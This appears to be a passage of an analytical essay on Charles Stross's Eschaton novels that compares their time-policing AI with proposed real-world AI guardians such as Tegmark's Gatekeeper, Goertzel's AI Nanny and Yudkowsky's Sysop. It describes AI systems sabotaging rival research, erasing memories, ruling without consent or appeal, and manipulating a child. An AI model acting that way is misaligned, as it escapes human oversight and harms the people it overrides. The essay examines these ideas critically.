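The officers chose the wrong remedy. An enemy that wants territory may retreat if it suffers heavy losses, but the Festival had no interest in ruling Rochard's World and would soon have left anyway. It wanted new information and would give almost anything in exchange. A government that had answered the telephone might have asked for something useful, perhaps even for the Festival to stop handing out weapons. Nobody in authority seems to have tried this, apart from the duke, who wished only for himself. The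 New Republic had trained its officials for generations to treat unlicensed communication as a crime, so they were unable to bargain with information, the one thing that would have given them influence.

The Festival is a good example of a powerful system that does great harm without hostile intent. The harm has several causes, and one is that people get what they ask for. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used tales about wishes to warn that a machine might pursue the goal people had given it and miss what they really wanted. The duke's adventures fit that warning, but the case of a revolutionary who asks for guns and shoots an official does not, because the revolutionary gets what he wanted and the official suffers.

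Other harm comes from passengers whom the Festival carries but does not control. The Fringe, a group that uses planets as material for art, sets off solar flares to make auroras and takes little notice of who lives below. The Mimes were part of the Fringe until radiation from a flare corrupted their data. They turned people into zombies, possibly in an attempt to communicate. The Bouncers, by contrast, destroy the fleet deliberately, though only in defence.

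The Eschaton kills on purpose and for a known reason, so people can stay safe by obeying its rule, as long as their neighbours do too. The Festival has announced no rule that the people of Rochard's World could obey to be left alone, and anyone who refuses to pick up a telephone still has to live among neighbours who picked one up.

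## What are the Eschaton's limits in Iron Sunrise?

The admirals in *Singularity Sky* gain nothing from their time loop, but in *Iron Sunrise* somebody successfully uses a forbidden weapon. It makes a star explode, which kills everyone on the planet Moscow, and the Eschaton does nothing to prevent it. The Eschaton also has gaps in its knowledge of the future, and it may have an enemy of its own kind.

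### A star with an iron core

Moscow's sun is a G-type star, like the Sun, and stars of that type do not explode on their own. Fusion heats a star's core, and the pressure of the hot gas holds up the layers above. Fusing light nuclei releases energy, but fusing nuclei beyond about iron absorbs it, because iron's nucleus is among the most tightly bound. Stars more than about eight times as heavy as the Sun form iron cores, which collapse and cause supernovae. The Sun is too light for that, and its fusion will stop at carbon and oxygen.

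The weapon gives a light star an iron core anyway. *Bronze Sunset* (2023), a blog review, describes it as speeding up time in the core by a few billion years, until the core turns to iron, and then returning it to the present. Markus, reviewing the sequel in 2008, says the weapon replaces the core with an iron crystal of the same mass. The two accounts agree if the crystal is the original core turned to iron.

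A few billion years would not be enough, because a core this light would never get hot enough to make iron. But in 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that even cold matter turns to iron in about 10^1500 years, because its nuclei very occasionally fuse by quantum tunnelling. A weapon that can run time at any speed could presumably make that much time pass.

Cold iron produces no heat and takes up much less room than hot gas, so the star's outer layers lose their support and fall inward. According to Fourmilab, the explosion that follows has a hundredth of the energy of a supernova. If that means a hundredth of the energy a supernova puts into light and flying debris, it is about as much as the Sun gives off in 80 million years. In an extract from the novel on the book site Whichbook, the radiation reaches the planet Moscow eight minutes later, and the planet lasts less than an hour.

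Wednesday's space station is 3.6 light-years away, which gives its people time to leave. A 2005 review of the sequel on Simon's Book Blog praises Stross for dwelling on the dead and the refugees. It contrasts him with E. E. "Doc" Smith, who smashes planets together in his Lensman stories with hardly a thought for the people on them.

### Does the weapon break the rule?

Kara.Reviews and Markus both call the explosion a causality violation, though the mechanism leaves some room for argument. Relativity lets clocks run at different rates, and a core that merely aged faster than its surroundings would never travel into its own past. But if the core really goes to the far future and comes back, it violates causality, because iron from that future changes what happens in the present.

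The New Republic's fleet made the same kind of trip when it jumped four thousand years forward and returned, but the Eschaton had an agent aboard to spoil the voyage. Moscow's star made a far longer trip and nobody interfered, so Markus asks why the Eschaton, which usually stops such weapons before anyone can use them, did not stop this one.

### Moscow's revenge

Moscow kept a fleet of bombers, armed with weapons that can destroy a planet, to retaliate for an attack it might not survive. After the explosion, they set out automatically for New Dresden, 35 light-years away, with which Moscow had a nonviolent trade dispute. The bombers fly slower than light and are almost impossible to detect or stop on the way.

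At 80 per cent of light speed, the speed Publishers Weekly gives, the trip takes nearly 44 years. The blast needed 3.6 years to reach Wednesday's station, and killers come for her about three years after she leaves it. Those three years cannot run from the explosion, because the blast would not yet have reached the station. Subtracting both periods leaves about 37 years, which is closer to Fourmilab's figure of 35 than to Markus's 30.

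The reviewers also disagree about how many people are in danger. Fourmilab's review gives 800 million, while Markus gives three billion. Evacuating even the smaller number over 35 years would mean moving more than 60,000 people off the planet every day. On Markus's figures, the rate would be about 270,000 a day, and he concludes that no ordinary fleet could move that many.

The alternative is to call the bombers back. According to Fourmilab, any two of Moscow's surviving ambassadors can send a recall code. Any three can send another code that cancels the recall and makes the ships ignore all later messages. Presumably this lets three ambassadors overrule two whom an enemy has captured and forced to call off the attack. But that protection requires five living ambassadors, and somebody is killing them. Once only one is left, nobody can save New Dresden. Anyone who controlled three could make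 its destruction certain, which would be a powerful threat against its people.

The messages to the bombers have to outrun light, or they would arrive too late. The novel's method is the causal channel, a pair of devices that hold entangled quantum particles and communicate instantly. Somebody must first carry the particles to both ends at less than light speed, which makes the channels very expensive, but slow bombers could carry their half with them. (In real physics, entanglement alone cannot send a message.)

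None of this breaks the Eschaton's law, because a bomber that flies slower than light cannot reach its own past. The edict doesn't forbid Moscow's dead government from killing every innocent person on New Dresden, so Rachel and the United Nations have to save them.

### Who destroyed Moscow?

Somebody framed New Dresden, and Publishers Weekly says the UN already knows this. Suspicion falls on the ReMastered, the totalitarian movement behind the attack on Wednesday's family, although Fourmilab and Simon's Book Blog call them only the "apparent" villains. The reviewers may be cautious because, as *Bronze Sunset* explains, the characters repeatedly find that they have blamed the wrong people, and the ReMastered are split into factions that work against each other.

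TV Tropes gives the most specific answer, that a weapon test accidentally set off the explosion. A separate entry mentions a rogue operation by a ReMastered officer, Vannevar Scott, and the test was probably part of it. When his rival Portia Hoechst takes over his department, she has his supporters killed. A fan-written wiki is weak evidence for a thriller's central secret, and no other review mentions an accident. But the claim fits the factions in *Bronze Sunset*, and it would explain why a movement that wants to rule planets destroyed a rich one.

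It is harder to reconcile with a plan to frame New Dresden, because the ReMastered would not have arranged a scapegoat for an accident they did not expect. They may have shifted the blame afterwards, when the bombers were already flying. Killing the ambassadors would then make sense, either to control the codes or to let the attack go ahead.

If the test was an accident, the Eschaton's failure looks worse, because it normally destroys people who merely experiment with such weapons. Here an experiment produced a working device, and the Eschaton missed both the preparations and the explosion.

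### The ReMastered and their unborn god

The ReMastered are plainly modelled on the Nazis. Their leaders put a "U." before their names, for *Übermensch* (superman), and Stross's working title was *Space Nazis Must Die*. According to TV Tropes, somebody created their ideology by taking Nazism and removing the parts that made it destroy itself. Fourmilab found them over the top.

Their way of taking over a planet is more believable. They use the threat of terrorism to create panic, then install their own leaders as the people who can restore order. *Bronze Sunset* compares this to the Reichstag fire of 1933, which helped Hitler suspend civil liberties, and notes that Stross probably wrote the book around the start of the Iraq war.

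Once in power, the ReMastered control ordinary people by conditioning. Some members of the reading group that Hamilton described thought a real society could slide into this without anyone intending it. It might start by adjusting the brains of murderers and rapists, which many people would support, and then correct more and more traits. One reader saw an early version of this in marketing that uses brain research to influence what people buy.

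The ReMastered can also copy a captive's mind. *Book Note* (DD-B, 2005) lists the book's technology as backups, cloned bodies, implanted memories, neural spikes and "meat puppets" (bodies under somebody else's control). The ReMastered can therefore reverse a death if they want to. Hoechst kills the girlfriend of a subordinate named Franz, then offers the possibility of reviving her if he cooperates. She can keep using the dead woman as a hostage for as long as the copy exists. Franz gradually changes sides anyway.

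Their larger aim, according to the review site Rambles, is to destroy the Eschaton. They want to replace it with a god of their own making, the unborn god. Fourmilab compares this god to the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point. Tipler argued in the 1990s that if the universe collapses in the right way, life in its last moments could perform unlimited computation. That life would be godlike, and it could bring back everyone who had ever lived by simulating them. A cult that believed something similar would have a reason to collect minds, because its god could restore people more easily from copies than by reconstructing them from scratch.

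The unborn god that the ReMastered are trying to build could be dangerous before it exists. The Eschaton also places itself in humanity's future, yet it acts on the present. If the unborn god ever learned to send information back in time, it could help the ReMastered build it, and they already have a weapon that tampers with time.

### Why did no warning come?

The Eschaton can receive messages from its later self, so it should have heard about Moscow in advance and should know how its struggle with the ReMastered ends. But according to TV Tropes, it has no memories from the future about the ReMastered, and this worries it. This would be one of the blind spots that Hamilton's readers suspected.

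The silence is alarming because an Eschaton that the ReMastered had destroyed could not send a warning. Suppose the Eschaton at first estimates a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous enemy will destroy it, and that its later self warns it about 95 per cent of the dangerous enemies it survives. Out of 1,000 such enemies, it survives 900 and gets no warning about 45 of them. The other 100 destroy it, so it gets no warning about them either. If it hears nothing about a dangerous enemy, the chance that this enemy will destroy it is therefore 100 in 145, or about 69 per cent.

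The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the enemy is dangerous. Nobody would send a warning about a harmless cult, so we could infer nothing from the lack of one. But the destruction of Moscow makes it hard to believe that the cult is harmless.

TV Tropes goes too far in saying that all indications point to a ReMastered victory. If history can change, as it apparently can in these novels, the missing memory is evidence about only one version of the future, and the Eschaton can still act to bring about another. The only source for the missing memory is also Herman, who may be hiding what the Eschaton knows or may not know it himself.

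Hamilton's readers recalled Herman offering a different explanation, that an intelligence equal to the Eschaton might be working through the ReMastered. Such an intelligence could tell the ReMastered when to hide a laboratory and could interfere with the warnings the Eschaton sends to itself. The unborn god would also be less of a superstition, since something like it would already be at work. The readers complained that Stross raised the idea in passing and then dropped it.

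A simpler possibility is that the Eschaton knew and let Moscow die. Herman had been Wednesday's invisible friend since childhood, probably since before the explosion, and she lived on a remote station belonging to the system that blew up. He may have been lucky to have a friend there, had friends like her in many places, or expected trouble. The second seems most likely, because an intelligence that relies on human helpers would want them everywhere, and so would need no foreknowledge to have one near Moscow.

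Even with perfect knowledge, the Eschaton would have trouble punishing the ReMastered. Its threats work best on a government with its own planet. The ReMastered spread by infiltrating other people's governments, so if they built a forbidden weapon on a planet they had only partly taken over, an asteroid strike by the Eschaton would mostly kill their victims. They could also use the Eschaton against an enemy by planting such a weapon on the enemy's planet. At the end of the book, Rachel discovers that they have infiltrated Earth, home of the UN inspectors the Eschaton partly relies on for its policing.

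### Herman and Wednesday

Wednesday's real name is Victoria Strowger. The name is probably a joke, since Almon Strowger invented the automatic telephone exchange and the Eschaton, according to TV Tropes, grew out of a telephone exchange. Herman speaks to her through her implants, and has trained and advised her. In return he asks for favours, including the errand during the evacuation of her station that made her a target.

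Herman can be seen as Wednesday's protector, since she survives only because of him. He taught her to notice and avoid danger, and he stays with her when she has nobody else. One of Hamilton's readers argued that Herman could not work with people without some understanding of them and some empathy. But understanding people doesn't require empathy, because a confidence trickster also has to understand them very well.

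Another reader in the group thought Wednesday's welfare was probably not a high priority for Herman, because he represents the Eschaton and may not have human motives. Kara.Reviews admires Wednesday for questioning whether he has her best interests at heart while she keeps using what he taught her.

The rescue doesn't show whether Herman loved Wednesday or merely needed her, because she is a witness and a trained helper whom he would want alive either way. Moments when her safety conflicts with his purposes are better evidence, and the clearest is the errand on the station. A friend who cared mainly about her would have told her to get on the evacuation ship, but Herman sent her the other way, and her family was later killed because of it.

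Herman might reply that the errand could help to save hundreds of millions of people on New Dresden, and that no one else was there to do it. Many people would accept that as a reason to ask an adult to take the risk. But Wednesday was a child who thought Herman was her friend, whereas Martin was an adult when he began working for Herman, and was paid. Her unequal position made it hard for her to refuse, and she didn't know enough about the danger to judge it. So the darker reading seems stronger, even if Herman is fond of her in whatever way he can be.

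The Eschaton can move nine billion people between the stars, but to search one abandoned station it has to ask a teenager, through Herman. It may be keeping its distance to avoid showing an enemy where it is looking. Or its attention may be thin in most places, and a girl with implants was the best it had within reach.

### Why the series stopped

The main plot more or less ends when Rachel and her friends avert the immediate disaster, but the contest between the Eschaton and the ReMastered has barely begun. DD-B wrote in January 2005 that the possible threat to the Eschaton "to my mind is never resolved". elfs (2007), in *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross*, was disappointed by a book that set the stage for a battle still to come. One of Hamilton's readers similarly complained that Stross raises many possibilities in the physics and explores only a couple of them.

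In "Books I will not write #4" (September 2010), Stross said he stopped the series because mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the universe broken. He discussed the decision again in "Crib sheet: Iron Sunrise" (2013), which a reader's blog, *Eschaton Series* (2013), summarizes as saying that he had painted himself into a corner.

TV Tropes places the mistakes at the end of the book but does not list them. The trouble probably lies with the Eschaton. Stross invented it so that starships could fly without time travel ruining every plot. If the ReMastered can build a causality weapon and escape punishment, other people can too, and time travel can again ruin the plot. If the Eschaton recovers its full powers, it can warn itself about the ReMastered and stop them before a third book begins. If a second godlike intelligence is involved, the two are rewriting the past against each other, and either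 could undo almost anything the human characters did. *Bronze Sunset* calls the loss of the next book unfortunate but unsurprising, given how hard it is to play with causality in a story that takes its science seriously.

The revision history may not have helped. In another post from the same month, "Books I will not write #2: Iron Sunrise Variations", Stross recalls writing the first version straight after *Singularity Sky*, before he had sold either book, then rewriting most of what he kept and cutting even more.

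The third novel had the working title *Space Pirates of KPMG*, after the accounting firm. In it, unpaid crews desert the New Republic's navy and turn to traditional piracy, boarding ships and stealing the cargo by force. This brings them into conflict with the established pirates, who board a ship, audit its cargo, let it go, and then pass the information to commodities traders at its destination.

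Suppose a ship carries so much of a rare metal that its arrival will push the price from 100 to 60 a tonne. A trader who knows this in advance can agree to sell 1,000 tonnes at 100, wait for the ship, buy the metal at 60 and make a profit of 40,000. The crew and cargo arrive unharmed, and nobody may ever notice the crime. A pirate who steals the cargo spoils the trade and makes captains hire guards.

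*Stross' Space Pirates*, the post that raised the warp-drive objection, questions whether there would be any cargo worth auditing. It argues that shipping goods between stars would cost too much and that interstellar trade would consist mostly of things like literature, art and philosophy. This is a fair objection to most space opera, but it applies less to the auditing pirates than to their violent rivals, because the auditors steal information.

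The outline centers on the collapse of the New Republic and a quarrel between two kinds of criminal, so the unborn god might not have been born in that book either. Stross later used a version of the pirates in *Neptune's Brood* (2013), which is set in a different universe where nothing travels faster than light and nobody has to police time travel.

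## Is the Eschaton a singleton, and would a guardian like it be desirable?

The Eschaton fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a singleton fairly well in *Singularity Sky* and much less well in *Iron Sunrise*. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, whether internal or external, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom does not mention Stross's novels, so applying his definition to the Eschaton takes some interpretation.

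### One agency at the top

The Eschaton acts through Herman and a few human helpers, but it could still be a singleton, because a single agency can have many parts. Bostrom would count a democratic world republic as a singleton, or even a set of cultures that all share the same values. He would not count a government of Earth if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. The colonies in the novels therefore rule out the United Nations as a singleton, but not the Eschaton, which founded them and can destroy any of them. The Festival is a harder case, because it travels where it likes, easily wrecks a war fleet, and apparently takes no orders from the Eschaton. But it poses no known threat, and a singleton can tolerate independent agents that don't challenge it.

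Bostrom allows for many singletons in one universe, provided they are too far apart to affect each other. In real physics the speed of light isolates them, but in the novels a rival a billion light-years away could in principle send a ship into the Eschaton's early history. The Eschaton therefore cannot ignore a distant equal, and its supremacy depends on knowing about places it may never have visited.

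The Eschaton had a perfect record against threats, as far as anyone knew, until somebody blew up Moscow's sun. One unpunished offence doesn't settle whether it is a singleton, because Bostrom's definition concerns what an agency is able to do. He says a superintelligent machine qualifies if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans, and the ReMastered hope to do both. The Eschaton could still be a singleton if it knew about the weapon and let the ReMastered use it, but it probably isn't one if it didn't know.

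The Eschaton levies no taxes, and although it once allocated territory by choosing new planets for nine billion people, it has shown no interest in borders since. This does not disqualify it as a singleton. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice from day to day because it only enforced certain background conditions, such as security. The Eschaton in *Singularity Sky* is much like this machine.

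Bostrom also thinks that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The Eschaton has solved one, the race to build time machines. It has not solved war, since Moscow's bombers are flying toward New Dresden and human diplomats have to get them called back. Perhaps it could stop the bombers and doesn't want to, but that is hard to assume when it had to ask a teenager to search a space station. It is certainly the strongest power anyone in the second novel knows of, but Bostrom's definition requires more than that.

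### Machines that would guard humanity

Several writers have proposed or imagined guardians for the real world. Their descriptions don't mention the Eschaton, so the comparisons below are this report's own.

The closest match is the Gatekeeper, one of twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). People would build this superintelligence to stop anyone from making a second one, and it would interfere in their lives only as much as that task required. It might begin by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If some researchers tried to build one anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their progress from their computers and memories.

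Like the Eschaton, Tegmark's Gatekeeper forbids one thing and prefers quiet sabotage. The Gatekeeper forbids building a rival superintelligence, which overlaps with the Eschaton's ban on time travel because anyone who can send information into the past can build a rival to the Eschaton. Tegmark points out that the Gatekeeper would be indifferent to everything else people did, and would not stop them from causing great suffering or going extinct.

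The Gatekeeper would also limit technology more severely than the Eschaton does. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) lists slightly subhuman robots and cyborgs among the things people could still have, but says that progress would stop there for good. Tegmark adds that if settling space requires a superintelligence, humanity might never leave the Solar System. The Eschaton's subjects do not have this problem because it settled them around other stars.

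The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a temporary guardian. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from rapidly changing its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. It would have to consider suggestions that it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI, which he hoped people would by then know how to build safely. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that prevents the Singularity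 forever.

One of the Nanny's goals would be to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. This is a more general form of the Eschaton's edict. Goertzel includes this goal for humanity's sake, but it could apply to harmless inventions as well as weapons, such as unbreakable encryption that might interfere with the Nanny's surveillance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known critics of AI development, proposed a guardian with wider duties in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He called it the Sysop, short for "system operator". It would run the Solar System, and later all of human space, much as an operating system runs a computer. He was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded minds live peacefully in separate communities called polises, each with its own software.

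Yudkowsky doubted that such a peace could last. If every new superintelligence founds its own polis, sooner or later one will attack everyone it can reach. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none of the first 100 is one is about 37 per cent, and for the first 500 it is below 1 per cent. Perfect defences would not be a solution either, because a ruling class could then torture trillions of minds and nobody outside could stop it.

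The Sysop would step in whenever somebody tried to create and abuse another mind. The Eschaton has no such rule, so the ReMastered can keep copies of murdered people as hostages without breaking its law. Yudkowsky did not want the Sysop to be a busybody, though. A man who disliked interference could do anything with the matter he owned, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at his neighbour's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would also let people choose between staying on Earth and moving to a computer, with an equal share of the Solar System for those who moved, whereas the Eschaton moved nine billion people without asking.

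Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI, rather than its programmers, should decide whether there would be a Sysop, based on the likely consequences. If the AI found that no single entity could be trusted with power, it would favour many independent civilisations instead. According to the blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), he presented the Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001 and now calls for a global ban on superintelligence.

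Tegmark's Protector God would look after people in secret. It might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, or averted an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone put down to luck. It would have to let some preventable suffering happen to stay hidden, much as British codebreakers in the Second World War let some German submarine attacks go ahead. Tegmark likens it to Goertzel's Nanny, except that it hides. Readers who credit the Eschaton with all the coincidences in *Iron Sunrise* are treating it as a kind of protector god. But a protector god could have stopped Moscow's attackers without being detected, for example by giving them strokes.

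### How much would a guardian have to watch?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a general argument for drastic measures against dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they require materials that are hard to make. If anyone could have built one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, Bostrom thinks many cities would have been lost, whatever governments did.

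His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

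A time machine that can erase history would be an extreme case of what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As long as only governments can build one, threats may be enough to deter them, but threats would not deter every individual who could build one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city, even certain punishment afterwards would be little help.

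The general remedy Bostrom describes combines extremely effective policing within states with strong governance between them. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the recordings as they come in and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom doesn't say whether people should build it. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone blandly conventional, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow alternatives.

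The Eschaton enforces its rule without freedom tags because it can receive warnings from its own future. No real guardian could do that. Goertzel's Nanny would depend on worldwide surveillance, and even the Gatekeeper would have to monitor attempts to build a superintelligence. Tegmark says the Gatekeeper would use the least intrusive technology possible, but if a small group could build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, the least intrusive surveillance that worked might still be very intrusive. The Eschaton is a misleading model for privacy under a real guardian because it makes enforcement without intrusive surveillance look much easier than it would be.

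The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making "easy nukes" scenarios more likely and warns of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, a guardian would prevent much less harm but still bring most of the same risks.

### States that police each other

Deterrence does not require a superintelligence to enforce it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and be able to dominate them. The other states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a government that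 expects this has less reason to start.

The methods escalate, as the Eschaton's do. States begin with spying and covert sabotage. They can move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and in the worst case to wider hostilities. The covert sabotage resembles Martin Springfield's. Nobody can predict exactly how an AI model's training will turn out, so a saboteur could make the result disappointing without arousing suspicion.

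Hendrycks and his co-authors would change a good deal about the Eschaton's approach, though. They want states to spell out the steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, whereas the Eschaton says only "Or else". They want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would spare civilians. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use the time to agree on inspections. They also reject a single project that aims for a monopoly on superintelligence, because rivals would have strong reason to attack it.

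In this system every state polices the others and is policed by them, so a state that abuses its position risks being sabotaged. But this policing may fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the others are doing and can sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance might make covert sabotage impossible. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes, and those threats could start the war they were meant to prevent.

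The table compares these arrangements with the Eschaton. Who can change the rule matters most for what follows.

| Guardian | What it prevents | For whose benefit | Who can revise the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eschaton | Time travel that could undo it | Its own, though others gain too | Only the Eschaton |
| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Coercion and abuse of other minds | Everyone, including newly created minds | The AI, if it predicts a better outcome |
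| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Technology that threatens its work | Humanity, until it can build something better | People can advise; control passes on within 200 years |
| Tegmark's Gatekeeper | Another superintelligence | People who want to stay in charge | Nobody, once it is running |
| Tegmark's Protector God | Disasters, if it can stay hidden | Humanity | Only the AI |
| Bostrom's stronger governance | Acts that could devastate civilisation | Everyone at risk | Whoever controls the institutions |
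| Mutual sabotage, in Hendrycks and colleagues | Bids for AI dominance | The states that take part | Those states, by negotiation |

### What a minimal guardian offers

A minimal guardian removes one catastrophic danger and otherwise lets people live as they like. They have to accept one prohibition, but can disagree about God, property or the good life. Under the Eschaton, Earth can have thousands of small communities that buy their laws from private firms while the New Republic keeps an emperor. Bostrom's argument also supports only a limited power, to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and gives no reason for a world authority to settle ordinary disputes.

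Whether such a guardian is worth having depends on how likely a catastrophe would be without it. Suppose ten billion people live under a guardian whose punishments kill an average of one million a year. If the chance of a disaster that kills everyone would otherwise be one in a thousand per year, the guardian prevents ten million expected deaths a year and is well worth having, at least by a simple count of lives. If the chance would be one in a million, it prevents only 10,000 expected deaths a year and kills a hundred times as many people as it saves.

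People living under a guardian would find it hard to tell which of these worlds they were in. They couldn't count the disasters it had prevented, so they would have to take its word for how many there were.

The Eschaton also leaves more freedom to societies than to individuals. The New Republic's government, for example, is free to stop its peasants from owning telephones. Yudkowsky designed the Sysop partly to prevent cruelty behind closed borders, and he would presumably consider the Eschaton's tolerance of the ReMastered a serious failing.

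A defender of the Eschaton could reply that a guardian with more duties needs more power to judge how people live. Almost everyone can agree that nobody should erase history, but there is much less agreement about what counts as coercion. A Sysop would have to decide, for example, whether it is abuse to raise a child in a strict religious order or to make a digital copy of yourself and set it to work, and it would apply the same answer everywhere.

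The Eschaton also leaves room for people to reform bad societies themselves. Bostrom lists several ways a failing state can recover: competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, some of its people leave, and foreign ideas and inventions seep in. All of these remain possible in the novels, and Rachel packs a cornucopia machine for the New Republic intending to help with the last of these. None of them would work against a bad singleton, because it has no competitors or neighbours.

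### Consent and appeal

Nobody agreed to the Eschaton's rule. The best defence is that a ban of this kind can't depend on unanimous agreement, because a single holdout with a time machine could destroy everyone who agreed. Most people never consented to the government they were born under either. When critics called Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny odious, he agreed, but said that government is odious too and apparently necessary.

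The comparison with government is weaker than it looks, because citizens can vote out a democratic government and even dictators die. Goertzel apparently saw this problem, since he gave his Nanny a time limit and required it to respect strong majorities. The Eschaton has neither constraint and may live forever.

A public debate in November 2026 concerned much the same issue. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, written for Axios, describes a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting this. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. According to The Straits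 Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, also warned against handing over society or losing human control.

By Amodei's standard the Eschaton is unacceptable, since it provides security without legitimacy. But the "never" in that standard may be too strong. Dead people have no self-determination to protect, and Bostrom thinks that someone who values national sovereignty could reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The standard is more convincing as a demand that people try every legitimate arrangement first. The Eschaton tried none before issuing its law on the day it introduced itself.

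People also have no way to appeal. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when he considered what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

A serious reason to leave out an override is that whoever controls it controls the guardian. Goertzel thought that if people suspected the developers of keeping a secret password, somebody might well capture and torture the developers to get it. But a guardian could hear objections without giving anyone a password. A government could describe its plan and ask whether it was allowed, as companies sometimes ask tax authorities for a ruling before a complicated deal. A government might use many such questions to work out exactly what the guardian allows, so the guardian would have to refuse to answer some of them. Even so, if Herman had plainly told the New Republic that its plan was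 forbidden, it might have kept its fleet at home.

### Dead bystanders

The Eschaton's harshest punishments kill bystanders, and only the lack of a gentler method could excuse that. Many people might accept this excuse in an emergency. Bostrom expects that the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if a few great cities had already been destroyed.

But a superintelligence should have many gentler methods. The Gatekeeper could erase a researcher's memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors, whose plan relies only on human spies and hackers, still look for ways to keep cities out of danger. If the Eschaton has to blow up a star to stop one laboratory, it is weaker than it appears, and people have less reason to rely on its protection. Otherwise, it is killing people for convenience or as a warning to others.

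### Who draws the line, and who chose the goals?

The Eschaton decides what its own rule means, and it has destroyed people merely for experimenting. It could use the same reasoning to punish work on almost any advanced physics. Goertzel's Nanny would have similar latitude, because new technology could threaten its work in ways nobody had listed in advance.

Goertzel compares the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. He may be right that such a machine would recognise a dangerous invention long before any human did. But deciding whether to allow it also requires a judgement about how much risk people should accept in return for knowledge or freedom, and greater intelligence does not give the guardian the right to make that judgement for them.

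The guardian's restraint also depends on its goals. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both argue that power corrupts humans because evolution shaped them to compete for it, and that a machine need not share this weakness. This is a good reply to the worry that power would gradually corrupt a guardian, but a machine can do as much damage by faithfully pursuing the wrong goal. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a friendly superintelligence. In that case, building a Nanny would not give people more time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most of them first.

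Goertzel thinks a limited machine would be much easier to build, since it would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning its own mind. That probably does remove one difficulty, but stating the goals correctly would still be hard. He concedes that the Nanny might even misread its instruction to be open-minded about having misread its instructions. A small error would matter more because the Nanny would control the world's robots for 200 years.

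Humans had no say in the Eschaton's goals. It leaves people alone because it wants to, or because it has nothing to gain by interfering, and it could change course at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the kindness depends on the master's will. The colonists are in much the same position, even if they rarely notice it.

People living under the Eschaton may still be better off than they would be with no guardian, if time machines are as dangerous as it believes and no human agreement could control them. That is a reason to tolerate the Eschaton, but a poor reason to build something like it. People who could choose their guardian could ask for clear rules, protection for bystanders and a date on which its power ends. They would also do well to try inspections and treaties first, since those can be abandoned if they prove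 to be a mistake.

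## Have the novels influenced thinking about AI?

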